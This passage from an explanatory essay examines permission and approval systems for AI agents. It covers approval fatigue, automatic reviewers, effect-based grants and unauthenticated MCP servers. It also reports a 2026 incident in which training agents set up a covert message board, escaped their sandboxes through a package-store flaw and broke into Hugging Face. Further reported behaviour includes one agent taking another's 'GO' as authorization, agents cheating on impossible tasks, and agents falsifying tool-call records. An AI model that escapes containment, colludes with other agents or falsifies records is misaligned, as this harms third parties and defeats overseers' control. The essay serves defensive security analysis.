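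Experienced users also supervise differently. Blockchain News, reporting on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, wrote that new users let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the figure was over 40 percent by their 750th session. The share of turns in which they interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent. Some of this increase is to be expected, because someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing instead of interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that Claude Code then required approval for each action by default, so part of the move away from approvals may just reflect people adjusting the product to their taste.

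Interrupting suits long jobs that go wrong gradually. It would not protect Ana's folder, because the whole folder can be sent in a single email before she notices anything.

### Reusable rules

Ana could avoid repeated questions with a rule such as "always allow email to my accountant". But people can write rules much broader than their purpose. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. In the company's breakdown, 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program.

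Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that use rules more selectively. Janus applies the user's standing rules first, then passes any call those rules don't allow to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The other lets people attach "allow", "ask" or "deny" to an action's consequences. Ana might choose "ask" for anything that discloses files to someone new, whether by email or by upload. Such a rule works only if the software correctly identifies an action's consequences.

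### Approving a whole plan

An agent can present its plan and ask for approval once, instead of asking before each action. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. People also seem to consider plans more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Some of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since developers also reject a plan when they want a different design.

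A plan leaves some details unspecified. For example, Ana might approve "read the invoices, add up the amounts, email the total to the accountant" before the assistant has looked up the accountant's address. If the harness treats her approval as covering whatever the assistant does next, the assistant can take the missing address from the seventh invoice. The harness must therefore compare each call with the plan and ask her again when the assistant departs from it or fills a gap from an untrusted source. If the assistant departs from the plan too often, Ana will again face the frequent prompts that the plan was meant to replace.

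### Learned preferences

Software can also predict how a person would answer a permission request. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 131 Android users over an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed a request that an app had just made, though the answer didn't affect the app. Participants wanted to block 60 percent of these requests.

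The researchers trained a model on these answers, the circumstances of each request, and habits such as how people locked their screens. When the model was confident, it decided by itself. Otherwise it asked the user. It matched people's answers 96.8 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for asking on first use and 25 percent for asking at installation. (Asking on first use did much better here than in the 2015 study, which relied on judgments that people made afterwards from screenshots.)

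At that accuracy, the model would still get about 32 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and an attacker needs only one such error. A system that learns from Ana's ordinary days has no examples of a stranger stealing her folder, and the thief can try to make the theft look like ordinary mail. A prediction that Ana would probably agree also isn't consent, because she hasn't considered the action. Zhou and Zhang note that the agent versions of this idea depend on how well a person's known preferences cover the new case.

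### Automatic reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model takes the place of the person who approves. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
2. For anything else, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking.
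3. If that judgment is to block, the reviewer reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software turns to the user.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The text of the stranger's invoice therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and an agent misled by the invoice can't persuade the reviewer to approve its calls. In Ana's task, the reviewer would see her request to email her accountant and a call that sends twelve files to someone else, which is enough to refuse the call. It would have more trouble if the stranger had supplied an email address resembling the accountant's, because it couldn't tell whether the address came from Ana's address book or from an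 invoice.

In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. It let through 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer also sometimes treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the current one.

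*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the figure doesn't predict the miss rate in everyday use. It does show that a reviewer can't make up for incomplete mediation.

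The reviewer caught more dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests than people who click through prompts. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that they had approved, and missed 6 that they had caught. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4 percent of the sessions using auto mode and 6.3 percent of those using manual approval. People mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

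Results on prompt injection are weaker evidence about the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models with no approvals and no reviewer succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. The same evaluation gives better evidence for a reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

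### Approving one exact operation

A system called SUDP makes sure that the action carried out is the one the user approved. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, the user approves a standard-format description of the operation. A separate component, the custodian, holds the credentials, checks the approval, and carries out the matching operation itself.

For Ana's email, the description might include the accountant's address, the full text of the summary and a statement that there are no attachments. If the assistant then asked to send a message to the stranger, the request wouldn't match the description, and the custodian would refuse it. The assistant couldn't bypass the custodian, because it has no credential for her mail account.

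The protection covers only what the description includes. If the format left out attachments, the assistant could add all twelve invoices to a message that otherwise matched. Ana still has to read what she approves, because the custodian would send the folder to the stranger if she approved that. Each operation needs its own approval, so using SUDP for every routine step would bring back the fatigue.

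### When should a person decide?

The argument for asking a person is strongest when nobody can undo the action, as with sending an email rather than drafting one. Wijesekera and colleagues argued in 2015 that showing phone users afterwards which apps had used their data helps most with reversible actions, which don't include disclosing someone's location. Ana may also have information that no reviewer has, such as a phone call in which her accountant mentioned changing firms. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it conceded in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who checks every action carefully.

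The opposing argument is that routine approval mainly shifts the blame onto the user. After the theft, the log would show that Ana clicked "allow". The assistant's maker could point to that click, even though the box gave her no way to tell the two emails apart. NIST warns that reflexive approval undermines the accountability people expect it to provide. By Anthropic's account, developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, so laziness isn't the main cause. The log would be fair evidence of consent only if it recorded what the box showed her as well as what she clicked.

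Reserving approval for irreversible actions partly answers this objection, because people would get fewer prompts. But that isn't enough, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts had tired them. The prompts also need wording that helps people notice the danger. "Send 12 invoices to an address you have never written to" would give Ana a reason to stop. The harness can write that sentence from the tool call and her address book, without relying on the assistant's explanation, which the stranger may have influenced.

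Some actions may be too dangerous for a user to authorize with a click. In auto mode, the reviewer is never supposed to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

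## What permissions can and cannot guarantee about an agent

Auto mode's ban on sending secrets fails whenever the reviewing model misjudges a case. A rule in ordinary software does not depend on a model's judgment. Wei and Xiong generalize from this difference, claiming that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI." Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend, and a control plane is the part of a system that governs what the other parts may do.

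### Three premises

The claim relies on three premises:

- Something can always go wrong inside the model, for example when planted text misleads it.
- A permission check gives the same answer whatever the model intends.
- To do harm, an agent has to cause some effect outside itself, and software can check that effect first.

If all three are true, a developer can limit the harm without knowing what the model is trying to do.

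The premise about models is well supported, since training can't rule out every successful injection. Wei and Xiong also consider an attacker who has tampered with the model so that its plans are harmful from the start. They treat the agent as "a talented, corruptible employee whose proposals are always checked at the boundary." The other two premises are more doubtful, and how well they hold depends on what the software checks.

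### Granting effects instead of tools

Permission to use a tool called "send mail" doesn't settle which mail. Wei and Xiong therefore propose granting effects. An effect consists of an action and a resource, with recipients and an amount where they apply. Ana's grant would contain two kinds:

- read each invoice in the folder
- disclose the summary to the accountant

The grant also specifies the task, the conditions under which the grant is valid (such as an expiry time), and any steps required before release (such as a review). It exists before the assistant makes a plan.

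The software needs an effect contract to compare a tool call with this grant. The contract is a signed list of everything the call could cause, including effects elsewhere, such as a copy forwarded to another company. If the mail provider supports it, the contract depends on the call's arguments, so it lists different effects for an email to the accountant and an email to the stranger. Each contract applies to one version of the service, and the software refuses any call without a valid contract.

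This caution can also block legitimate work. If the mail provider can certify only that "send" may disclose anything to anyone, the software has to refuse the accountant's email as well as the stranger's, and Ana gets no work done until the provider writes a more specific contract.

Wei and Xiong also rank effects by whether anyone can undo them. A standing grant can cover reading, as well as changes that someone can reverse with some effort or expense. Disclosures and most payments are irreversible, so they need fresh approval from a person. Under this rule, Ana would have to approve the email even though she had asked for it.

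### Five results and what they assume

Wei and Xiong prove five results about this model, including the one that planted text can't widen a grant. The proofs are short because the assumptions do most of the work, and Wei and Xiong state them openly:

| Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Delegation never adds authority. | Grants and credentials arrive signed, and every effect passes a check. |
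| Data cannot widen a grant. | The same, and contracts leave nothing out. |
| Every effect that occurs is in the grant. | The same as for data. |
| Agents sharing a budget cannot exceed it. | One shared record is always available, checks and reserves in a single step, and recognizes retries. |
| No restriction is lost between systems. | Every effect passes a check, and each protocol carries labels and restrictions unchanged. |

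The budget result applies to one task at a time. An attacker could split a large purchase into many small tasks, each with a new budget. Wei and Xiong address this by also limiting each person's total spending across all tasks. With a limit of $50, the system would refuse the eleventh $5 task.

Some of the assumptions are false today. Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for labels, so a restriction can disappear when a request passes from one to the other. Contracts for other companies' services would have to come from developers' descriptions, code analysis and observed behavior, all of which can miss things. If someone steals the key that signs a service's contracts, the guarantee fails for that service until its owner replaces the key.

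Wei and Xiong say they have specified this layer but not measured it in operation. They compared 55 recent systems with their model and found that none implements all of it. They also concede that the machinery could add too much overhead for ordinary use. The results therefore show what a complete system would guarantee, but provide no evidence yet that anyone can build and run one.

### Harm within the grant

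Even a complete permission system would allow some harm, such as a false total in a summary the agent sends to an accountant. Wei and Xiong exclude the quality of the agent's work from their guarantees.

An action can also become harmful after someone permits it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its owner has tested in calm markets. In a turbulent market, the same trades may be reckless, although neither the agent nor its permissions have changed. Shajari's system links each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the evidence no longer applies, the system might lower the agent's trading limit or require a person's approval.

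Permission changes also need to cover trades already waiting in a queue. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, the limit is lowered and the version becomes 42. Software at the final step rejects the order because it was approved under the old version.

Shajari tested this only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The approach also needs conditions that software can observe, such as volatility. Shajari notes that writing down a requirement doesn't guarantee it if nobody can observe or enforce it. Many social and ethical requirements fall into this group, according to Shajari, and "don't mislead the accountant" probably does too.

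### Effects that a request does not show

Software can check every effect in advance only if each request also reveals its effect. A request to email a named recipient reveals much of its effect, but a request to run a program may reveal only the program's name. A service that secretly keeps a copy of Ana's invoices would pass the check if its contract didn't mention the copy.

An agent can also use an ordinary operation to send a message, as in Lampson's covert channels. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents for many of these training tasks. But the company had given them a shared credential for the store, and according to its technical report, they set up this message board without exploiting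 any flaw. Each note was a permitted write, and the store had no rule against separate agents using the notes to work together.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Two months later, agents using a similar message board broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents' sandboxes were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

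The boundary between the sandboxes and the internet failed. The agents could reach the package store, and the store could reach the internet to download software. The agents themselves exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to make it send other internet requests for them, which made the store a confused deputy.

Outside the sandbox, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

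METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

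Nobody had planted an instruction. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. The agents believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One had decided against running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, until another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead, although the other agent had no right to authorize anything. It had treated data as authority, in this case data from a fellow agent rather than a stranger. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part.

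### What the intrusion does to the argument

A permission check may return the same result whatever the model intends, but the model's intentions affect whether the check remains in place. An ordinary program that is refused access usually reports an error. These agents kept looking for a way around the refusal, and after enough attempts they found flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. A stolen credential is a simpler way past a check, because the service accepts it as valid.

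Wei and Xiong's theorems assume that an attacker can't control the software that enforces the rules. The intrusion doesn't contradict the theorems, but it shows that this is a large assumption for agents that are good at breaking into software.

A defender of their claim could reply that OpenAI's permissions were too loose, since many workloads shared one credential and a service inside the boundary had a route out. OpenAI agrees that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but says nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

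Some of the most useful controls would have acted on the model's behavior. In a test created after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and harness of its public products. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran both tests knowing what had happened, so the results probably overstate how effective its safeguards would have been. Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts. A security tool had flagged unusual activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

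OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to stay within their permissions even if they find an exposed credential. This is alignment work meant to protect the permission system.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing.

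### Servers with no check at all

An agent doesn't need to find a flaw if a server accepts requests from anyone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how common this is. (This is a different team from the Zhou and Zhang who wrote the survey.) They collected 28,715 possible servers from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one MCP's opening message. They identified 7,973 live MCP servers. Wei and Xiong cite the share without authentication, and the full breakdown is:

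| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55 percent figure does not measure leaks. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected to it could have obtained more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

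They then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of them, anyone could register an application with a return address of their choice, as the attacker did in the example of Ana's stolen consent. On 72, the consent page didn't show where the access would be sent, so even a careful user could approve the wrong request.

These 119 servers are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues needed servers that registered new applications automatically and could be tested from start to finish. They had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be safer. They also did not access real users' data, so they did not show that every flaw leads to theft.

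Similarly, *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) found that 380 of the 414 MCP servers it examined did not use OAuth, although some of those had a fixed token or key. In a larger group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered callers without credentials a way to run commands on the server.

For Wei and Xiong, one service without a check is one hole in the guarantee, even if every other service enforces Ana's grant.

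### Agents as possible insiders

Companies already have to protect themselves from people with legitimate access, such as dishonest employees, and Google DeepMind treats its own agents as a similar risk. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the company acknowledges that nobody may ever fully solve alignment, and its plan adds layers of security to catch agents that turn against the company. Its safety and alignment lead, Rohin Shah, told Fortune that the question is how to limit the harm if alignment, "the first line of defense", fails. Google DeepMind (2026) also wants the wider industry to adopt layered security for agents.

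Comparing agents to employees is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular agent is trustworthy. A bank limits and monitors what its tellers can do without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. The comparison is also a reminder that misconduct must be detected and stopped as well as prevented, as OpenAI's missed warning shows.

But companies control employees with much more than permissions. Shajari points out that an employee may be able and permitted to do something but still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Professional standards, supervision, and fear of losing a job or reputation encourage this restraint. Some of these controls have software equivalents, such as approval by a second party, but an agent has no career to lose, and a company can't assume the agent will recognize an exceptional case as an experienced employee would. An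 agent with an employee's permissions is therefore under less control than the employee.

Critics of replacing alignment with authorization as the means of control usually argue that the two prevent different failures. A narrow grant can keep the folder safe even if a well-meaning assistant follows the instructions in the stranger's invoice, but only the assistant's own honesty and competence could prevent it from sending the accountant a false total. Wei and Xiong accept this distinction in their conclusion, writing that authorization doesn't make an agent's behavior competent or benign. Their argument for authorization is sound as advice not to rely on a model's good behavior where software can set a limit. But it goes too far in ranking authorization above alignment, because the limits last longer when the agent isn't trying to break them.

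### Measuring what an agent could still do

Most tests of agents count what the agents did. Suppose two assistants each face a thousand planted instructions to email a folder to a stranger, and neither sends it. The first has permission to email only the accountant. The second can email anyone, but its model happened not to follow any of the instructions. Both get the same score, although the second could still send the folder to a stranger later.

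Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that evaluations should also examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible. Their formula for checking whether controls preserve a policy P suggests what to look for:

α(E(M(P))) \ Allowed(P).

This is the set of actions that the controls permit but the policy does not. The set is empty for the first assistant, but for the second it includes sending the folder to any address.

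Wei and Xiong propose six measurements, including how long an agent can keep acting after someone revokes its grant, and how many approvals a person has to give per task. Two of them concern excess authority. Let C be the effects granted, U the effects that occurred, and N the smallest set of effects that would have been enough for the task:

- share of the grant used = |U ∩ C| / |C|
- over-grant index = |C \ N| / |C ∪ N|

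Suppose Ana's assistant may read 12 invoices and send the summary to any of the 50 people in her address book. This grant permits 62 effects, and the task needs 13 of them, the 12 reads and one send. If the assistant uses only those 13, it has used 21 percent of the grant, and the over-grant index is 0.79. If the grant covered exactly those 13 effects, the assistant would use 100 percent of it, and the index would be 0.

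Counting effects can be misleading because it gives each one the same weight. Suppose the exact grant contains one mistake that lets the assistant send the whole folder to the stranger. The grant now allows 14 effects, the assistant uses 93 percent of them, and the over-grant index is only 0.07. These figures look far better than those for the address book, even though the one unnecessary effect is the theft. A better measure would weight each effect by the harm it could do, perhaps starting with whether anyone can undo it. Nobody has yet tested Wei and Xiong's measurements at scale.

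Any such measurement also needs records that the agent can't change. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied, agents had replaced some tool calls or their results with false ones, mostly as small trials. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records. Wei and Xiong would calculate their figures from a separate ledger of effects, which is safer as long as agents can't reach it.

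None of these calculations would have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because a list of permissions doesn't include what an agent could do through an unknown flaw. The only way to find that out is to try, and OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its isolation continuously. If a model gets out, the company learns of an effect it had wrongly thought impossible. It learns much less if none does because, as Anderson noted in 1972, a failed break-in doesn't show that a system is secure.
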